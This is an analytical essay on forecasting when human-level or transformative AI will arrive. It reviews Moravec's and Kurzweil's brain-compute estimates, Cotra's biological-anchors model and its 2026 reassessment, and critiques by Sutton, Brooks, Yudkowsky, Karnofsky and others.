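By Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware became cheap enough almost exactly when he had predicted human-level AI would arrive. Grace observed that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun by 2015. It had not, so at least one of these assumptions was false.

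Grace also disagreed with Moravec's $1,000 threshold. A computer at that price, running 40 hours a week for a few years, costs about 16 cents an hour, but a person doing the same work may earn hundreds of times more. She thought someone would build a human-level machine by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, which puts the date a little over a decade earlier than Moravec's.

Other ways of measuring the brain gave different prices. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range of $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015 for hardware that moves information as fast as a brain. If that price also falls tenfold every four years, it reaches $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028. Enough disk storage for a brain's contents cost less than ten cents an hour. We can't simply add these prices, because hardware bought for fast communication also does arithmetic.

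Moravec became more cautious. Grace reports that in 2009 he thought the cost of computing was no longer falling as quickly, and that closing the gap with the brain would take another 20 or 30 years. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

### Kurzweil's plan for the software

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is probably the best-known forecaster to base predictions on the brain's computing speed. According to AI Futures Project, he and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

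In an exchange on the website Edge in the early 2000s, Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence, although critics often describe him as thinking that faster computers will produce intelligence by themselves. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was improving quickly, and the researcher Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

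He didn't expect software to improve as fast as hardware. By his estimate, programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make programmers 32 times as productive and computing a billion times cheaper. His forecast depended on learning methods from the brain that programmers would otherwise have had to invent.

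It is too early to judge Kurzweil's date. Even if AI reaches human level on his schedule, developers probably won't have built it from models of brain regions, as he planned. Today's strongest systems are instead large neural networks trained on text and other data. Kurzweil did allow for other routes, but a correct date would not by itself show that his reasoning was right.

### Cotra's estimate of training compute

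Moravec and Kurzweil used the brain to estimate the compute needed to run a program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the compute needed to train one. Her forecast was for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, though she thought a single system with this effect would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

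Her model first estimates how much compute a developer would need to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then estimates when someone will be able to afford it. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, the result is the probability that the required compute will be attainable by a given year.

The first part uses six biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate the right amount. Three of them start from the brain's speed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she assumed that a machine would need ten times as much because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. She then used the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the machine would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. She considered this slightly smaller than the number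 of synapses in the brain.

To get from the size of the model to the cost of training, she used this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from, which grows with the model's size. H is the length of each example in seconds, which she called the effective horizon length.

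In one of her examples, a developer wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra guessed that it would need at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. She took K as 1,700 and α as 0.8, so the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. Each example lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds, because it takes roughly that long to see whether the model has learned a game well. Multiplying the number of examples by the seconds per example and the FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

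### How long the examples have to be

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, which is how long a model must run before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be checked almost immediately, but the results of running a company might not be known for years, and all the computation a model performs in that time yields only one training example.

Cotra based her argument for long horizons on people's ability to learn a new skill from much less experience than a neural network needs. She thought evolution had probably produced this ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, each lasting months or years. A developer who wants the same ability might need examples of similar length.

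There are also ways to avoid this. A person can judge each small step of a long project, as an adult praises a child for doing homework whose benefits come years later. A model might also break a long problem into short steps, or learn something from short tasks that works equally well on long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about twenty minutes. It fought so well from moment to moment that its mediocre long-term strategy didn't matter much.

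Cotra therefore used three cases, with typical horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each horizon is about a thousand times longer than the one before and requires about 3,000 times as much compute.

### The lifetime anchor and the other two

The simplest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that gives:

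10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That was only about ten times the compute used to train DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft and whose training run was the largest of 2019. The largest runs today use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times a human lifetime's worth. If a developer could get human-level AI by giving any reasonable learning program as much computation as a growing brain uses, someone would have done it by now.

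Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough. AlphaStar had needed about 10,000 human lifetimes of practice, and the language model GPT-3 had read about as much text as a person could in 100 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. So she raised the middle of her estimate to about 10²⁷ FLOP.

She then argued that if 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, since training AlphaStar cost only about $1 million and the profits would be enormous. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to about 10²⁸.

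The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one performed about as much computation as a tiny worm, 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP each second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. She thought developers could probably need less computation than this, because nothing pushes evolution to use less.

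Under the genome anchor, a brain-like model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, though each training example lasts years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. The mouse genome is about the same size, so by this reasoning, training a program that learns new video games should have cost only a few million dollars, but nobody had made one.

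The table lists the six anchors with the probability she gave to each.

| Anchor | Middle estimate of training compute, 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
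| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude. Cotra acknowledged that the probabilities rest on intuitions that others may not share. The weighted result at least makes the uncertainty explicit, but the biology narrows the answer only slightly.

### From training compute to a date

The second part of the model estimates when a developer could afford the training. Scott Alexander described its assumptions in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long summary on his blog. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra made three assumptions about how this would change:

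- Spending on the largest training run would rise from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, and then double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's economic output.
- The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years.
- Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these lead to a date. Training with 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, thousands of times the world's yearly output. If cheaper computing and better methods each halve the cost every two and a half years, the cost falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. It reaches the cost of training in about 2044, at roughly $600 billion. The ceiling on spending would delay this by about a year.

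Cotra's full calculation, which covered the whole range of anchors, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought the result was most useful for setting rough limits. He argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that developers will probably go from having too little compute to run a human-sized model to having far more than even cautious estimates require, all within this century. If methods then hold back progress, developers will have strong incentives and several decades to improve them.

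### Checking the growth rates

The dates Cotra forecast haven't arrived, but we can already check her assumptions about growth. John Crox checked them against measurements from Epoch AI in 2025, in a review of a later model that builds on hers. Alexander applied Crox's results to Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
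|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is the assumed total growth divided by the assumed efficiency growth. Actual training compute alone grew as fast as the model's assumed rate for compute and methods combined.

Cotra was fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, even though she wrote before the current boom in data centers. She didn't account for developers also lengthening their training runs. Her largest error, in efficiency, explains about three quarters of the difference between 3.6× and 10.7× on a log scale.

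Small differences in yearly growth add up over a long distance. Alexander put the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between the 10²³ FLOP of the largest training runs around 2020 and the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

At 3.6× a year, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years (12 / 0.556), so counting from 2020 it would be complete in 2042. At 10.7× a year, it takes about 12 years (12 / 1.029), which gives 2032.

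Constant growth is a simplification. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows by only about 2.5× a year after 2025, partly because spending can't keep multiplying forever. This is one reason her median was 2052 rather than 2042. The measured rate may not last either. Twelve years at 3.6× would raise training compute almost five-million-fold, which would require enormous quantities of chips, money and electricity.

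### Why the efficiency estimate was too low

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on progress in algorithms than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure and improve their performance on something nobody has built.

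A 16-month halving time means efficiency growth of about 1.7× a year. Even without her adjustment, her estimate would have been well below the measured 3×. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the image task, but many remained for the most advanced AI.

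If efficiency grows 3× a year and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the cost of training meets the available budget in about 2032 instead of 2044, at roughly $13 billion.

The sensitivity of Cotra's forecast to individual assumptions was easy to miss. In his 2022 summary, Alexander changed several of them at once, including the probabilities of the anchors, the ceiling on spending and the pace of hardware and software progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't matter much. But he had made hardware progress slower and software progress faster, so some of the changes canceled out. Changing one assumption at a time would have shown how much each one mattered.

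Some readers noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that are uncertain and change over time. By then, Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040.

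### The later model by Davidson

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in 2023. In his model, AI can speed up its own development before it reaches human level by doing part of the research on chips and software. He guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of intellectual work to AI that can do all of it would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

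In 2025, Crox updated a version of Davidson's model that forecast AI able to do all economically valuable work around 2040. The update moved that date to about 2030. Faster growth rates brought it forward to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgment that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the estimated training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, so the date of 2030 is less secure than the measured growth rates.

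Alexander noted that 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but those people have seen the same trends, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't settle whether Cotra's probabilities were wrong. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. If it does arrive by then, that will be five-to-one evidence for a forecaster who had given it 50% over Cotra.

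### How the scoring holds up in late 2026

In February 2026, Alexander overstated the role of compute when he attributed the improvement in AI since 2020 to it. By his own growth figures, more compute accounts for only about 54% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, and better methods account for the other 46%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had objected that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no such break with existing methods, and that judgment has held up better, since the strongest systems of late 2026 are still large neural networks.

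His conclusion about the horizon lengths is harder to accept. He thought the short-horizon anchor was ruled out because AI systems could already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours but weren't yet human-level. Since then, the best models have progressed to software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples in training, and a model may be able to do tasks much longer than those. Much of the training of current models still consists of predicting the next piece of text. Their success on long tasks may therefore be a sign that models can learn such tasks from short examples more readily than she feared.

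The short-horizon anchor also requires more compute than anyone has used. Cotra's table is based on the methods of 2020, so we have to adjust a recent training run for efficiency gains since then. Efficiency growing 3× a year for six years improves by a factor of about 730, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ and well below the short-horizon anchor of 10³¹.

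The conversion makes a large difference. Epoch AI once projected training compute assuming no improvement in methods. In that projection, developers would not pass the lowest anchor until around August 2030. They would have enough compute for three of the six anchors by 2050 and for all six by 2080.

If effective compute keeps growing at 10.7× a year, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2032. Cotra lowered the probability of the lifetime anchor because companies could already afford that much compute but had not built transformative AI. The same argument will apply to the short-horizon anchor if developers pass 10³¹ FLOP without building transformative AI.

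## Arguments for and against treating hardware as decisive

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all assumed that computing power helps predict when human-level AI will arrive. Some of the best-known critics of hardware forecasts reject that assumption but still think that more computing power makes AI more capable.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for hardware comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods that win in the long run are general ones that can use more and more computation. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge about the task. Over a longer period, far more computing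 power becomes available, but by then the added knowledge has made the program complicated and hard to scale up.

Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs succeeded at Go about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA in the 1970s, some entrants wrote programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. These programs lost to statistical ones that used more computation and had less built-in knowledge. Vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features, but neural networks that learned their own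 features did much better.

This is good evidence that hardware matters, but also that algorithms play a large part. A program made of fixed rules gives the same answer on a faster computer, only sooner. Search and learning can use the extra speed to find better answers, but they are algorithms that people had to invent. Sutton wrote that the turning point came when massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use".

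The lesson therefore helps researchers decide what kind of method to look for, but not predict how long finding it will take. A forecaster in 1997 who knew the price trend in computing perfectly would still have had trouble predicting the date of the victory at Go, because it depended on programs learning to judge who is ahead in a position, which the 1997 chess program had hardly needed to do.

It is also unclear how far Sutton's lesson extends. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agreed that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asked which problems that holds for. Sutton's examples were chess and Go, which have a clear winner, and speech and image software, which a programmer can check against correct transcripts and labels. He gave no examples from work in which it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

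### Brooks on where the human effort went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognizing images. People designed it to apply the same small filters all over a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks thought that making a network learn from examples that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would multiply the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

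Brooks regarded collecting and labeling training data as another way of building in human knowledge, with engineers working on the data instead of the program. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no built-in way to recognize a color under changing light. Engineers could teach it to do so by collecting and labeling enough pictures.

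Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton objected to building in what people know about a subject, such as how a grandmaster thinks, and he listed convolution among the few things that modern vision networks still build in. Later work weakened Brooks's example, which was also convolution. In 2020 researchers at Google trained an image network without it. The network did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat the best of them when trained on hundreds of millions. Convolution was valuable while data and compute were scarce and much less so afterwards, as Sutton would have expected, although the new design, the transformer, was also a human invention.

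A reader who commented on Brooks's post took a position between the two, arguing that built-in knowledge helps if it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but that it is not obvious how to find such knowledge. The reader expected the best systems always to combine some built-in knowledge with brute force.

Brooks's remarks about cost bear more directly on forecasting, because Sutton's argument depends on computing getting steadily cheaper. According to Brooks, some chip designers were reporting that the computation on a single chip, which once doubled every year, might now take twenty years to double. He also thought it unsustainable that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. So far, developers have kept training compute growing at about 3.6× a year by spending far more and by using chips designed for neural networks. He was right that most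 universities can no longer afford to take part. If spending levels off before chips improve enough to make up the difference, his objection will matter again.

### Cheap computing as a source of ideas

Supporters of the hardware explanation can also argue that hardware deserves some of the credit given to human ingenuity. Researchers usually find good algorithms by trying many of them, and cheap computing lets them try more. Chess programmers, for example, used it to refine the formulas their programs use to score positions.

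More computing power also changes which ideas look promising. Suppose one method gets 60% of answers right on a small computer and 65% on a large one, while another gets 40% on the small computer and 90% on the large one. A laboratory with only small computers will drop the second method, however cleverly it runs the test, and researchers will see the method's value only when they have better hardware.

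A rough historical comparison also supports the case for hardware. The computing power available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude since the 1950s, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. If a tenfold increase in either contributes about equally to progress, hardware accounts for most of the progress. But nobody has shown that the contributions are equal. Ten times as many researchers might produce more progress than ten times as much computing power, or less if they all try the same things.

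Hardware also influences which algorithms researchers pursue. New kinds of chips are slow and expensive to develop, so researchers mostly look for methods that run well on the hardware they have. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which favors neural networks that consist mostly of such multiplications. A better method that needed a different kind of chip might remain undeveloped for years.

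Even if cheap computing leads to new ideas, it is still difficult to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because two research groups with the same computers can find the same method years apart. A forecaster would need to know how long researchers usually take to find a method once they have enough hardware for it.

### More hardware, less understanding

Yudkowsky was arguing against hardware forecasts long before Cotra's model existed. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic book on catastrophes, he called it highly questionable to treat computing power as the only thing that makes AI possible. He thought futurists outside the field talked about hardware because it is easy to measure. Understanding of intelligence had also advanced, he argued, but that progress was hard to chart.

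Yudkowsky's chapter suggests asking for the minimum understanding needed to build AI, rather than the minimum hardware. That minimum falls as hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case. It produced human intelligence with no understanding, by keeping useful random changes, but it used an enormous amount of computation. A research team with less computing power has to make up for it with more understanding.

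This concedes a good deal to the hardware explanation. If more computing power lowers the understanding needed, cheaper computing brings AI closer even when nobody learns anything new about intelligence. This worried Yudkowsky because he saw no reason why brute force would also make AI safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, more hardware probably increases the danger because developers can rely more on brute force. Yudkowsky denied, however, that there is a fixed amount of hardware that forecasters could wait for.

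Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and its prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet the difference in what the two species can do is enormous. He concluded that software matters more than hardware, and that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software. The same facts could also support the case for hardware. If the human brain is mostly an enlarged ape brain, then evolution produced general intelligence largely by scaling up an existing design. The comparison can't settle the matter unless we know how much changed besides brain size.

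In the 2008 blog post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed ways people hoped to get AI without understanding it, including typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying the brain part by part, and rerunning something like natural selection on an enormous computer. None of these produced today's systems, but developers now train large neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. More hardware has therefore made up for some lack of understanding, a trade he described in the post.

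His colleagues were firmer about the role of software. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman et al. (2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and reported that most of the field agreed. Muehlhauser (2012) refused to assume that hardware trends determine software progress. The field did need new insights after 2010, including the transformer, but it then got much more out of them by adding hardware, which the 2010 paper had not led readers to expect.

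### Three quantities and one chart

Yudkowsky returned to the subject after Cotra's report. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, with later forecasters and finally with Open Philanthropy. He wrote everyone's lines, so his opponents are only as good as he made them, but the central argument is clear. The arrival date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

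C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the compute available, K is knowledge, and R is the compute required by someone with that knowledge. Forecasters have good charts of C. Yudkowsky argued that they have no chart of K and know almost nothing about R.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose available compute grows tenfold every four years. The table gives the number of years until there is enough, depending on how far short compute falls today and how quickly new knowledge reduces the amount required.

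| Today's shortfall | No new knowledge | Requirement falls tenfold every four years | Requirement falls tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 16 years | 8 years | about 3 years |
| 10-billion-fold | 40 years | 20 years | 8 years |

The hardware trend is the same in all six cases, and the answers range from 3 to 40 years.

Since 2021 researchers have filled in part of the missing chart by measuring how quickly new knowledge lowers the compute required for things AI can already do. That requirement has been falling by a factor of about 3 a year. The size of today's shortfall is still unknown, and biological anchors are an attempt to estimate it.

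Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed machine could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in the time it takes to recognize a face must involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by performing a vast number of operations at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel operations one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks that take the brain a great many operations should therefore take a chip far fewer.

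He also claims that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, but this is weaker support. Critics dispute the figure, and even if it is right, it measures the energy spent on each operation, not the number of operations that thinking takes.

None of this lets us predict when human-level AI will arrive either. The best possible design may need much less computing power than a brain, but the first design that works could be far from the best. Yudkowsky thought the first working design could need more computing power than a brain or less, and that we can't call the two equally likely.

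### Twenty watts

The essay's best-known argument compares computing power with electrical power. It goes as follows:

1. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.
3. The reason is that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Neurons spend it pumping charged atoms across their membranes, and chips spend it switching transistors.
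4. Brains and AI systems also use computation in completely different ways. This is less obvious only because we know less about how either of them does it.
5. If it were valid to date AI by matching the brain's use of one resource, it would be valid for energy. It isn't valid for energy, so it isn't valid for computation.

The fourth step is the important one. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how the two systems compute should not make the comparison more convincing. Someone who learned exactly how both work would probably find enormous differences, and a forecaster can allow for that before learning the details.

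The analogy counts against any argument that infers a date for human-level AI directly from the brain's speed. Engineers could supply 20 watts in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could use it to run a thinking machine. Similarly, a computer can reach the brain's speed long before anyone knows how to program it to think. Moravec's hardware date passed around 2009, when nobody yet knew how to do this.

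The analogy between operations and watts also fails because operations are more directly related to thinking. If a brain does its job with a certain number of operations, then some program needing roughly that number can do the same job on a computer. But the brain's use of 20 watts doesn't guarantee that a computer can match it on 20 watts, since an inefficient machine may not be able to run any useful program on that much power.

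Computer scientists can also sometimes prove the minimum number of operations a task needs. A program that sorts a million names by comparing two at a time must make at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, on any hardware. This shows that two very different machines can be subject to the same minimum, although nobody has a similar proof for intelligence.

How closely brains and computers correspond in practice is an empirical question. Carlsmith's comparison of the visual cortex with an image-recognition network gave results for the whole brain from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the connection is real but loose. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, that range spans about 18 years of progress, not counting any computing needed for training.

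Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec argue that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, existing supercomputers should already be doing better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. The challenge is fair, but agility also depends on a good body, and robotics engineers have struggled with motors and sensors as well as software.

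### Running the model backward

Cotra's model assumed that advances in knowledge would halve the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that developers would look for a different method that needed less compute and used it in a way the model didn't describe, rather than just making the same method more efficient.

Yudkowsky tested the assumption against the past. At the assumed rate, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a team with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing power should have been able to reproduce anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. To play Go at a professional level, the team should have needed only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class professional in 2016. He thought this was absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train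 networks with more than a few layers.

This is a strong argument against the rate of progress in Cotra's model, which did turn out to be too low, but a weaker one against measuring efficiency at all. If methods had improved by 3× a year over those 15 years, they would have become about 14 million times as efficient, and the claim that 2006 methods needed 14 million times as much computing power is much harder to call absurd. But 3× a year is a recent measurement, and the old methods may have been unable to produce some results with any amount of computing power.

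Yudkowsky also gave an example of how the route might change: the "mixture of experts", a network that saves computation by using only a few of its many parts on any given input. He didn't expect the technique to go anywhere, but many of the largest models now use it. That supports his view that researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, and that nobody can say in advance which ones. Yet the technique improved the kind of network that Cotra had in mind rather than replacing it.

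He also noted that Cotra's median forecast, around 2050, was thirty years away when she wrote. He credited Charles Platt with the half-joking rule that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fit the rule very well. Even a perfect fit would be evidence about forecasters' habits, and a forecast that puts AI thirty years away can still be right.

### Karnofsky's loose upper bound

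Karnofsky replied that the essay attacked a claim he wasn't making. He thought biology could suggest an upper limit on the compute that AI requires, not the exact amount. He guessed that human researchers would need no more computation to produce intelligence than evolution did, because evolution has no foresight and can't use theory. Evolution and engineering differ greatly, but most of the differences favor the engineers, so they don't refute his guess. He acknowledged that the comparison is loose and depends on intuitions that some readers won't share. He also accepted that Cotra's report won't change the minds of people who expect AI sooner for unrelated reasons.

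This succeeds as a reply to the 20-watt argument. An upper bound requires only that the second process be no more wasteful than the first, even if the two use computation in different ways.

It is less clear whether the bound is useful. Yudkowsky's essay gives evolution's total as about 10⁴³ operations, 100 times Cotra's 10⁴¹. By one estimate, a hypothetical swarm of solar-powered computers that captured the sun's entire output could perform about 10³⁶ FLOP/s, so it would need three to four months to complete 10⁴³ operations. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which neither figure includes. One objection to Karnofsky is that the forecast would hardly change if the bound were 10⁶⁰.

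Defenders answer that an upper bound on the computation needed can be informative even if we never reach it. Suppose someone proved that a training run 100 times larger than today's largest would produce human-level AI. A sensible forecaster would then raise the probability that 10 times is enough, because researchers often find ways to do the same job with a tenth of the computation. The objectors accept this for factors of ten. But they argue that a ten-billion-fold saving nearly always comes from a completely different method, and that forecasters can infer very little about the new method from how much computation the old one needed.

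I find the objectors more convincing about evolution. The evolution anchor is the most secure upper bound, but it is much too high to help forecast a date. The other anchors have problems too. The lifetime anchor and the anchors based on a brain-sized network are low enough for developers to reach, so they could help forecast a date, but they aren't upper bounds because nobody knows whether any training method would work with that much compute.

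### Progress measured in effective compute

Alexander defended Cotra's biological anchors in a February 2026 review, arguing that effective compute had grown steadily since 2020 and that no unforeseen method had made her calculation irrelevant.

Critics soon replied that a change of this kind had already happened. Recent models work through a problem at length before answering, which improves the answer without a larger training run. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier steps between numbered GPT models had each increased it roughly a hundredfold. Defenders of the anchors reply that the extra compute needed to run these models soon costs more than hiring a person, and that the technique therefore gave AI a one-time jump but left the longer trend mostly unchanged.

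Effective compute can't distinguish between them, because by definition it counts anything that improves results at the same training compute as an efficiency gain, whether it is a small adjustment or a new way of using the machine. A smooth line could therefore include many changes of method. It does show that the changes so far have added up at a fairly steady rate, which is more than Yudkowsky expected anyone to be able to chart.

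The rejoinder also questioned whether multiplying rough guesses can work here. If an estimate is the product of five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, good guesses for the other four won't correct the result. Cotra's training horizon could be that far off, since it grows about a thousandfold from each of her three cases to the next, and the required compute grows with it.

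Averaging several anchors doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the median. His argument supports only the median, not the probabilities Cotra gave to very early and very late dates. The rejoinder went too far in treating the worms as a reason to distrust the remaining anchors too, because the estimates of the brain's speed rest on separate measurements.

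### The case for a missing insight

Most of these critics argue only that hardware can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr went further and argued that hardware was no longer the constraint. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021) considers four possible constraints on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability: data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and missing theory.

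The obstacle to human-level AI was a lack of theory, lsusr argued, because nobody knew how the brains of mammals work. Data was already plentiful, since the internet holds more of it than a person's genes and life experience combined, and more hardware wouldn't bring existing algorithms to human level. lsusr also doubted that the software would be too complicated to write, because the brain's core learning algorithm would probably fit into a handful of scientific papers, but admitted that this was gut instinct. Anyone who could build an artificial mouse brain, lsusr thought, would find language easy to add. Once someone had the necessary insight, lsusr saw a better than even chance that the resulting algorithm would run well enough on ordinary chips for a startup to build a superintelligence.

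A commenter pointed out that this combines two separate questions: what existing algorithms could do with more hardware, and what better algorithms could do with existing hardware. The answer to both might be superintelligence. Showing that a new insight would be enough doesn't show that it is necessary. When lsusr asked which existing algorithms the commenter had in mind, the first suggestion was something like GPT-3 with 100 times the compute.

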